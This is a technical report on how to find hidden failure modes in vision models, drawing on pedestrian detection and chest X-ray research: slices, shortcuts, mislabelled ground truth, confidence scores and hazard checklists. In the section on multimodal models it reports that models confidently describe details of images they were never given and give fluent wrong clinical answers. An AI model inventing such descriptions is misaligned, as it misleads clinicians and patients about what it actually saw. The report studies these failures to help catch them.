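# Finding unknown failure modes of learned vision systems before deployment

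## How a learned vision system works and what counts as an unknown failure

A learned vision system consists of a camera or scanner, its settings, and software that interprets the images using a model fitted to example images. Such systems find pedestrians for cars, match faces at borders and flag suspicious areas on chest X-rays. To build a model that finds pedestrians, engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its answers mostly agree with the marks, so nobody writes rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

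The result can be very accurate on average and still go wrong, again and again, on one recognisable kind of image. That is a failure mode: a kind of situation in which the system errs much more often than usual. It is an unknown failure mode if the people responsible for the system have neither anticipated nor measured it. (Deliberate attacks, in which someone doctors an image to fool the system, are a separate subject with separate methods.)

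### Training, testing and thresholds

The labels for a pedestrian detector are boxes that people have drawn around the pedestrians in each image. They serve as ground truth, meaning that they count as correct when someone scores the system, even if they contain mistakes. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs the model on an image, compares its boxes with the labelled ones, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference.

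Few teams train a vision system from scratch. For *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) started with networks already trained to classify everyday photographs. They added layers that output a person's position and height, then trained the full networks on labelled street scenes for up to 50,000 steps. They kept the saved version that performed best on separate validation images.

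Engineers test a model on images held out of training because it can score very well on its training images by more or less memorising them. Many hold out two sets, one for choosing between versions of the model and one for the final score, because the version that scores best on the first set tends to do a little better there than it would on new images. But held-out images normally come from the same collection as the training images, taken in the same cities with the same cameras.

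A detector outputs boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. Someone picks a threshold, and the system reports a pedestrian for each box that scores above it. To count errors, a tester compares the reported boxes with the labelled ones. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least about half of the total area they cover together. A reported box with no match is a false positive. A second box on the same person also counts as one, though Feifel and colleagues reasonably regard that as less disruptive to a car than a detection on empty road. A labelled pedestrian with no match is a false negative, or miss. The miss rate is the fraction of actual pedestrians that the system misses.

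The threshold has a large effect on the miss rate. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on street images containing about 195,000 labelled pedestrians. One of them, ALFNet, missed 7% of the people when every box counted, 34% at a threshold of 0.25, 44% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.75. Another, Cascade R-CNN, rose only from 1% to 11% over the same range. Lowering the threshold also lets in more false positives, because it accepts boxes in which the detector has little confidence. A threshold of 0.5 isn't a neutral choice either. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter, where a 50% cut-off works badly if spam is very rare or if losing a genuine message is the worse mistake. For a car, a miss may mean hitting someone and a false positive may mean braking hard for nothing, so a buyer can learn little from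 an error rate quoted without its threshold.

### The camera is part of the system

The model receives only the numbers a camera produces. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, divide the process into four steps: light arrives, the sensor turns it into an electrical signal, the camera's electronics clean up and colour-correct the signal, and an image file comes out. Later steps cannot restore detail that the sensor did not record. Three settings control the exposure. A higher ISO makes the sensor more sensitive but adds speckle. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture brightens the picture but leaves only part of the scene sharp. Most cameras choose these settings automatically, and manufacturers tune that choice to please human eyes, which may not suit a model.

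The effect can be large. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 labelled photographs, re-photographed the prints at five light levels, and ran 12 model configurations on the results. Average accuracy was 54% with small prints and a wide lens setting, and 88% with larger prints and the lens zoomed in, although the photographs, lights and models were the same. Exposure mattered about as much. With the larger prints and zoomed lens, accuracy was 88% on automatic exposure but averaged 59% across 27 manual exposure settings. Twenty photographs is a small sample, but a 34-point gap on the same pictures is hard to dismiss.

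The same experiment raises doubts about an earlier result. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the model's own score to choose the exposure, and reported large gains over automatic exposure. When Yuan and colleagues took the same 20 photographs from that study's published recordings, the method was far ahead, at 49% against 28%. In all four of their own arrangements, it was slightly behind. They could not isolate the reason, but print quality, light metering and the camera model are all possible causes. An error rate therefore applies to a model with a particular camera set up in a particular way, and test results from before a camera change do not describe the new system.

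Distribution shift is any difference between the images a team used to build and test a system and the images the system processes in use. A new camera, a new city, the first snow or a different hospital's scanner can each cause it.

### Slices, and what an average hides

A slice is a set of images that share a describable property, such as showing pedestrians at night in the rain. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* uses vintage cars as its example. A slice's error rate is its number of errors divided by its number of images.

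To be interesting, a slice needs a shared property as well as a high error rate. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that anyone can collect every image the system got wrong and obtain a set with a 100% error rate and no information in it. A shared property predicts where the next errors will fall, so engineers know what to photograph more of. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the usual formal test, which counts a group as an error slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a margin fixed beforehand. They warn that a group can pass this test through careless grouping alone.

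That warning depends on the distinction between systematic and random error. Every system makes some random errors, which follow no meaningful pattern, such as misreading a blurred frame or an odd shadow. Systematic errors recur whenever a particular property of the input is present.

An average can hide unknown failures well. Suppose a company builds a pedestrian detector for cars and tests it on 10,000 street images. For simplicity, an image counts as wrong if the detector misses a pedestrian in it or reports one who is not there, and as right otherwise.

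| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at night in the rain | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 294 | 3% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 374 | 3.74% |

The slice makes up 2% of the images, so the overall rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 3% = 3.74%. Suppose the engineers fix the problem, so that the detector does as well at night in the rain as anywhere else. Errors in the slice fall from 80 to 6, the total falls to 300, and the overall rate becomes 3.00%. The fix lowers the overall rate by about 0.7 percentage points, which a team could easily attribute to ordinary variation between versions.

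A slice raises the average error rate by its share of the images times the gap between its error rate and the error rate on the other images, here 0.02 × 37 points. A smaller slice can therefore have a worse failure rate with less effect on the average. If the detector failed on all 20 images of some rarer kind, the average would rise by less than 0.2 points.

The average can improve while the slice gets worse. Suppose a new version cuts errors on the ordinary images from 294 to 264 but raises errors in the slice from 80 to 100. The overall error rate drops to 3.64%, so a team that looked only at that figure would release the new version, even though it now fails on half the images of pedestrians at night in the rain.

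Chance can't plausibly explain the 80 errors, because at the ordinary 3% rate, 200 images would produce about 6 errors and only rarely more than a dozen. In a small slice, though, chance can easily produce a high error rate. One error in ten images is a rate of 10%, over three times the usual, but at the ordinary rate about a quarter of ten-image groups would contain at least one error.

In real models too, high average accuracy can hide low accuracy on a subgroup. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a model to spot neckties in celebrity photographs, which they had selected so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together. The model was right for 99.1% of people without neckties, but for only 51.9% of those who also wore glasses. Glasses had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not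 in general.

They could compute the second figure only because somebody had already recorded who was wearing glasses. Most image collections include few such records. Embeddings can partly substitute for them. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents an image so that similar images lie close together. Some embeddings put text in the same space, so a phrase such as "a photo of a racecar" lies near photographs of racecars. A computer can use this closeness to group unlabelled images. Slice discovery, the automatic search for failing slices, is based on this grouping. The groups do not come with names, and Gannamaneni and colleagues note that it is often unclear what the images in a group have in common.

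### Doubt and confident mistakes

Scores determine what the system reports, and they also help its operators spot doubtful cases. For a classifier, a model that sorts whole images into categories, the usual confidence score is the highest probability the model assigns to any category. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the system acts on answers with high scores and abstains on the rest. An operator can send those abstained cases to a person for review, but the system acts on high-scoring errors without that review.

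In the invented detector, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a person later reviews every image with a box scoring between 0.3 and 0.7. A pedestrian in the rain who scores 0.45 is a false negative, but the reviewer will see the image. If the pedestrian scores 0.02, or gets no box at all, nobody reviews the image. Nobody reviews a false positive such as a shop-window dummy that scores 0.98, either. These unreviewed errors are confident mistakes, wrong outputs that the system does not mark as uncertain.

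*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses a toy example to explain how unknown unknowns arise. A model learns to tell cats from dogs using images of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the model may rely on colour alone. If it does, it will label every white dog "cat" with a high score, so the errors will cluster and can't be detected from the scores.

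Confidence scores still help identify failures. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026), a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs failed on 64% of cases in the lowest-confidence quarter and 6% in the highest-confidence quarter. Reviewing low-confidence cases would catch many of these failures but miss those in the highest-confidence quarter. Scores also tend to be too high. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image classifier had an average confidence of 98.1% on images where its accuracy was 92.4%, so it made about four times as many errors as its scores implied. The wildlife detector in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) produced only 13 detections with a score below 0.4 across 48,165 labelled animals and objects, which shows that it was decisive on familiar data but not how often it was right.

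Part of the problem is that a confidence score discards information. In the main model that Shin and Kim studied, the score reduces an embedding of 768 numbers to a single number. For any given image, small changes to the embedding affect the score in only one of 768 directions, and changes in the other 767 barely affect it. Shin and Kim built an extra check that uses some of the discarded information, and it matched or beat the plain score in 382 of 385 test conditions, mostly by small margins. The check cannot catch an image whose embedding looks exactly like that of a typical member of the wrong category.

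### Known, suspected and unthought-of failures

Whether a failure is known depends on what people know, unlike whether a mistake comes with a high score, which depends on the system. The same 80 errors in the invented detector could fall into any of three categories.

If the company tagged its test images by weather and time of day and found the 40% by counting, the failure is known. It is still dangerous, but the company can collect more rainy night scenes for training or restrict where the car may drive itself.

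A failure can also be suspected but unmeasured. For example, an engineer has noticed that headlights smear on a wet lens and worries that the system will fail in those conditions, but the images have no weather tags, or only a handful show rain at night. The obvious but expensive next step is to take pictures on wet nights and count the failures.

In the last case, the team has considered night and rain separately but never together, and the 80 errors remain unexplained among the 374. This is an unknown failure mode. No one will commission pictures of rain at night, because no one has listed that condition. A remark from a test driver could make it a suspected failure without any change to the software.

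In the research literature, Lakkaraju and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" to mean mistakes a model makes with high confidence, whether or not anyone foresaw them. A team may already know, for example, that its model confidently mislabels white dogs. A failure that nobody foresaw may also come with low scores, and a routine review of doubtful images will then probably find it. Failures that are both unforeseen and confident are the hardest to find.

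The search for unknown failures has a rough order. A team lists the conditions in which people will use the system and tests each one, then measures error rates for different groups of people. Next it looks for failing slices that nobody has labelled, using both software and people who search for mistakes the system makes with high confidence. It makes new test images where it has too few, and checks that the failures it found are real. Outsiders then audit the system, and monitoring continues after release.

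## Why ordinary testing finds some failures and misses others

In the example of the invented pedestrian detector, an ordinary test recorded all 80 of the errors the detector made at night in the rain, but the team learned nothing about the pattern from it. Whether testing reveals a pattern depends mostly on how people built the test set, and partly on how the system behaves when it is wrong. Much of the best evidence comes from medical imaging, especially chest X-rays.

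### Properties that nobody labelled

An untreated pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can be fatal. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for reading chest X-rays from a public collection of 112,120 images. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The collection had no labels for drains, so the radiologist labeled them in the test images.

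The team scored the model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, who were the patients it could have helped. The overall figure mostly reflected its performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

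In hidden stratification, a labelled category contains unrecognised subsets, and the model does much worse on some of them. Once someone has labelled a subset, testers can find the failure by counting the model's errors on it. But hospitals keep records for other purposes, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures often do not correspond to the recorded information. Some properties, such as subtle differences in the image signal, never appear in clinical records, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

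Adding labels afterwards is slow, and automatic labelling introduces errors. CheXpert, another large public collection of chest X-rays, has no drain labels either. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second model to detect drains. The model had an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, and its less certain predictions were discarded. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected five X-rays and found that three had a visible drain but were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mislabelled ones are a reason to distrust small differences between the "drain" and "no drain" groups.

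Oakden-Rayner's team compared three ways to find such subsets. Experts can list and label them in advance, but they will miss any subset they don't think of. Someone can read through the errors, as the radiologist did, but this depends on that person spotting the pattern. Software can group the images by their embeddings. A simple version of this worked for the drains, which appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error group and 17% of those in a high-error group.

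Grouping images by their embeddings can also miss failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training pushes a model to drop details that don't help with its task. If the embeddings retain no trace of the scanner's noise, grouping them won't separate the noisy images.

### Rare cases

Oakden-Rayner's team also studied a hip fracture detection model with an AUC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle. These subtle fractures were 6% of the cases but roughly a third of the misses (about 4 of about 12).

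Four misses in 38 were just enough for the researchers to rule out chance. Among 29 fractures lower down the thigh bone, the model found 95.7%, or all but about one, which is equally consistent with a small weakness and with none. Rarity therefore leaves the model few examples to learn from and the tester few examples for detecting its failures. The subtle fractures were also among the rarest, so the study can't fully separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

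When a disease is rare, the choice of metric can hide a system's failure to detect it. If one patient in a hundred has a pneumothorax, a system that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the success rates on patients with and without the condition, so always answering "no" scores 0.5. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared doctors with multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, on X-rays from intensive care. On pneumothorax-related findings, the models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.500, while the doctors' averaged 0.773 on good-quality images and 0.986 on poor ones. The doctors' higher score on poor images is odd and probably reflects how few positive cases there were.

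### Test images that share the training images' shortcuts

A shortcut is hard to detect if it also works on the test images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The researchers then tested the model on held-out images from both places and on images from a third hospital network, in Indiana.

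| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital because AUC compares pairs of patients. In the pooled set, most pairs match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, so knowing the hospital is nearly enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

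The model could easily have identified the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a second model to do this, and it correctly identified over 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and from NIH. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most patches of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital without them. Even within Mount Sinai, a model distinguished emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

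To show that the shortcut caused the inflated scores, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC was 0.899 on the held-out images and 0.641 on the Indiana images. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way. The rise in AUC on the held-out images is much larger than its uncertainty, though, and it came from a change that made the model no better at recognising pneumonia.

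A cruder version of the problem occurs when the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. According to *More slices, less truth*, papers on magnetic resonance images usually report accuracy above 95% when they choose test images at random, and 60–90% when they test on patients who aren't in the training set.

Testing at another hospital helps but has limits. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many groups published early in the pandemic. The positive images came from journal figures and websites and the negative images from NIH, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. On images from Spain, the model lost half its predictive performance. Models they trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region,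 also did badly elsewhere.

Some of the performance that remained may also have come from shortcuts, because a shortcut that works at the new hospital raises the score there. In both collections, models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

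A team can also test the images before training anything on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each check for one kind of shortcut. They found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This check takes little effort, but it covers only the shortcuts for which someone has built a detector. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that collecting more images does not necessarily remove a shortcut either.

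### Wrong ground truth

MURA is a public collection of bone X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal. In the part that a radiologist reviewed, 92% of the fractures had originally been labeled abnormal, but only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease, the ordinary wear of joints, had been. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model on the original labels, and its AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 on joint disease.

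Joint disease was also the most common of the subsets they examined, at 43%, so a failure can stay hidden in a large slice as well as a small one. If the labels leave out a worn joint, a model's correct detection is counted as a false positive, while the output of a model that also leaves it out is counted as correct. The slice's error rate then mixes the model's mistakes with the labellers', and only new labels can separate them. Grouping by embedding did not help here, as joint disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group.

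The researchers suspect that radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports, in which case the missing labels did little clinical harm. Labelling rules can matter more when they differ between sites. The Mount Sinai rule counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which probably explains part of the gap in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH. Some labels are also obviously wrong. Pedersen's team found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in a collection of chest X-rays.

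### Errors that raise no alarm

When every image in a test set is labelled, a high-confidence error counts the same as a low-confidence one. High-confidence errors go unchecked only when some images have no labels and people review just those with low confidence scores.

Large new models also make confident mistakes. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real practice. A surgeon graded all 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The wrong answers read fluently and expressed no uncertainty. The paper also reports that the systems tend to stop reading an image after the first finding. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, the results are weak evidence of how often these failures occur in ordinary use.

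Some teams flag images whose embeddings lie far from those of the training images. This catches obviously strange images, but subtle changes in how a scanner acquires images can degrade performance without triggering a flag.

People may also notice errors while using a system, but they notice false positives far more readily than misses. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a system for moving urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. It correctly cleared 97% of X-rays without a pneumothorax. The researchers calculated that if 1% of patients have one, 12.5% of the system's alarms would be genuine. Out of 1,000 patients, that implies about 30 false alarms, 4 true alarms and 6 patients with a pneumothorax who trigger no alarm.

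Many of those six would presumably have small collapses, which the system was not meant to find. Still, a radiologist would see all 30 false alarms and could complain about them, while the six missed patients would look like healthy patients on the worklist. The researchers chose a setting with few false alarms because they worried that radiologists would otherwise start to ignore the system. That is sensible, but tuning a threshold in response to complaints tends to add misses.

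### Failures at one setting

Testing a model on four types of camera may reveal little about how it will perform on a fifth. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random numbers used to start part of the training. Their AUCs varied more on a camera type absent from the training images than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. When the researchers compared two of the models closely, they found that the models' scores were about equally trustworthy on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in trustworthiness on the new one.

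They call the cause underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training images and score equally well on the test, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. The team showed this on a larger scale with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard model for classifying photographs. Average accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

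In another test, two copies gave different answers to 51% of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

Underspecification differs from a shortcut like the chest drain, which most models trained on the same data will learn because the wrong cue predicts the label. With underspecification, the data don't determine which cue a model learns, so retraining can introduce or remove a failure without changing the test score. A test result therefore applies only to the trained version that was tested. Teams can use this variation to look for failures by training several copies of a model and examining the images on which the copies disagree, which requires no labels. This method won't reveal a shortcut that all the copies share, because they will make the same mistake.

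The evidence on people is weaker. Ten skin-condition models with similar overall accuracy varied more on one skin type than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03, from 798 images), but chance could account for the variation on the other types the researchers checked. Thresholds can create the same kind of blind spot as cameras. For example, the UK police's face search tool has a failure that depends on its threshold setting (discussed under independent audits).

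### Whether heat maps expose shortcuts

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the model's answer. If a model relies on a hospital's marker, the map should highlight that marker without anyone having to label anything in advance.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this idea by planting shortcuts. In hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children before puberty. In other versions they added a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. They then checked that the models relied on these shortcuts. A model counted as relying on the tag only if adding one to an untagged image changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

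When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, heat maps worked fairly well. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to a perfect map of the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. The blurred background was much harder to detect. The maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the model uses it.

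An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images, where the map has no tag to highlight. On these images, maps from models with and without the shortcut differed, with similarity below 0.4 for three of the four methods. But the engineer has only one model, so there is no other map to compare.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Besides heat maps, some participants saw which training images had most influenced an answer, and others saw how much the answer depended on concepts such as stripes. These are the median ratings of the model that relied on a shortcut:

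| Tool | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The tools made people hesitate, but only those who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the model. The participants were not radiologists, and specialists might do better on images they know.

Some evidence suggests that explanation tools can help find shortcuts. In the COVID-19 study, heat maps often highlighted the left and right markers on the X-rays. DeGrave's team then swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays, and the model's predictions changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. However, the team already knew from the pneumonia research that markings on an X-ray could be a shortcut, and they confirmed this one with the swap, not the heat maps. *Explainer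 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo's team, argues that some explanation tools may reveal unknown shortcuts and proposes a common score for comparing the tools. Even a good score would not show whether a person looking at the explanations would notice a shortcut.

Heat maps are useful for noticing possible shortcuts, particularly for someone who knows what a marker is and why it shouldn't matter, but they are poor evidence that a model has no shortcuts. Researchers are now trying to automate the noticing as well. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent, instead of a person, has to identify the chest-drain shortcut.

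### Large pretrained and multimodal models

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. Larger models learn from far more images, often paired with text, so they might depend less on the quirks of a single hospital.

Results for chest drains are mixed. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure suited to rare diseases. The sixth detected pneumothorax no better than guessing. But when Pedersen and colleagues trained a simple final layer on top of MedCLIP, one of the five, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. That gap is a sixth of the one in the 2019 study, although unreliable drain labels make it hard to know how much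 of the improvement is real.

Other shortcuts are easier to show by editing images. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays of healthy chests, then tested four published models on the edited images. Adding one disease also changed the models' predictions for other diseases, usually upwards, as if they had learned that diseases tend to occur together. The generator may have caused some of this, because it unintentionally enlarged the heart in 35–50% of images for most diseases. The enlarged hearts are less likely to explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia.

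General-purpose multimodal models can also use the wording of the question as a shortcut. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the picture and 38% without it, where guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o, an older model, usually refused to answer without the picture, which was the better behaviour but reduced its score to 3%.

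*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of four leading models from 2025 on six widely used benchmarks. Without any images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to any X-rays, it beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists.

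These results cast more doubt on the benchmarks than on the models. GPT-5 gained 28 points from the pictures in Gu's test, so it was clearly using them. But a score that a text-only system can match doesn't measure how well a model reads X-rays, much as the pooled score at Mount Sinai and NIH didn't measure how well a model recognised pneumonia.

Written explanations don't solve the problem. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and the descriptions looked just like those of real images. If an X-ray fails to upload, a hospital could still receive a plausible report on it.

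### What each kind of failure needs

The table matches each kind of failure to the methods in the rest of the report. The rows for rare cases, shortcuts and wrong labels correspond to the kinds of slice that researchers plant when they score slice discovery software.

| Kind of failure | What makes it visible | Section that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The property already has labels | Counting errors separately for each group | Measuring error rates for different groups of people |
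| Nobody has labelled the property | Grouping the errors, then naming what they share | Searching test results for failing groups that nobody has labelled |
| The case is rare | More images of that case | Listing the conditions of use and testing each one; Testing with generated images and simulated scenes |
| Training and test images share a shortcut | Images from elsewhere, or edited images in which the shortcut and the label disagree | Testing with generated images and simulated scenes; Independent audits |
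| The ground truth is wrong | Fresh labels from experts | Checking that a failure is real and estimating how many remain |
| The system is confidently wrong | People checking high-scoring answers | Having people search for confident mistakes |
| Nobody notices a miss | A separate record of what was there | Trial running and monitoring after release |
| The failure appears at one setting or in one trained version | Repeating the test for each camera, threshold and version | Listing the conditions of use and testing each one; Independent audits |

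## Listing the conditions of use and testing each one

A team can count its detector's errors on rainy nights only if someone has thought to record which images were taken at night and in rain. The most direct way to look for unknown failures is therefore to write down how people will use the system, turn that description into a list of conditions, and collect images for each one. This turns up failures that ordinary held-out images miss, but the people who write the list can leave conditions out.

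### Describing where and when the system will run

Engineers who build self-driving cars call the written description an operational design domain. It sets out the roads, places, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to work. Uber set such limits for the self-driving cars it was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents. The cars could drive themselves only on non-highway routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph. The company ruled out heavy rain and snow, allowed wet roads, and set no limits on lighting.

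A hospital can write the same kind of description for an X-ray system, listing the scanner models, the departments, the patients, the people who take the images, and any software that handles the files between the scanner and the system.

Such a description gives the boundaries of use but says little about what the camera will record inside them. The next step is to pick out the factors that change the image and choose a few levels of each. One way to do this is to follow the light from its source to the object, through the air and the lens, and into the camera. For the invented pedestrian detector, the result might look like this:

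| Factor | Levels to test |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, dusk, night with street lamps, night with headlights only |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow |
| Distance | 10, 25, 50 and 80 metres |
| Pose | Walking, standing, crouching, pushing something |
| Clothing | Dark, white, reflective, bulky |
| Occlusion | Fully visible, legs hidden, half hidden, mostly hidden |
| Lens | Clean, wet, dusty, scratched |
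| Camera | Four models that the company fits to its cars |

If the company sells the detector abroad, country becomes a ninth factor, since streets, vehicles and clothes differ. Pedestrians also differ in skin tone, age and sex, which the next section covers.

The levels involve guesswork. If the detector loses people only between 30 and 40 metres away, the distances in the table will miss it.

### Hazard checklists

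People tend to list the conditions that have caused them trouble before. Chemical engineers counter this with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team divides a plant into parts, lists the properties of each part, and combines each property with standard words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". The team must then consider what each combination could mean and what harm could follow.

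In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues listed what can go wrong in computer vision. They divided the process into seven parts: light sources, the medium the light travels through, single objects, objects affecting one another, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. These parts had 52 properties in total, and pairing each property with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three of the authors worked on each part. After a year, the team had 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can suggest several problems.

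Some entries are obvious, such as "less" applied to exposure, which gives an image too dark to show detail. Others would be easy to forget. For example, "close" applied to reflective objects gives a mirror that is nearer than expected, so the system mistakes the reflected scene for a real one.

They tried the list on stereo vision, which measures distance by comparing the images from two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged that 552 did not apply and that 106 could not be checked by looking at the images, which left 289. The experts then searched three public test sets for examples of each. They found 76 of the 289 hazards, about a quarter, in KITTI, a set of street scenes, and 57 and 34 in two sets of indoor scenes. Each missing entry also describes a picture that someone could take.

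A long list is useful only if its hazards cause errors. The experts outlined the hazards in the test images, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on those images. The error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, depending on the algorithm and test set. Randomly placed patches of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image. The KITTI figures are less reliable because only 37% of the outlined area had ground truth, and the laser scanner that supplied it also has trouble with reflections and very dark surfaces. But *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) found a similar pattern with nine algorithms and five test sets, where images with hazards tended to be difficult.

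The list has since grown to over 1,000 entries, according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. Zendel (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, asks whether the same conditions also disturb lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar also depends on light, so adding it to a camera may protect less than engineers expect.

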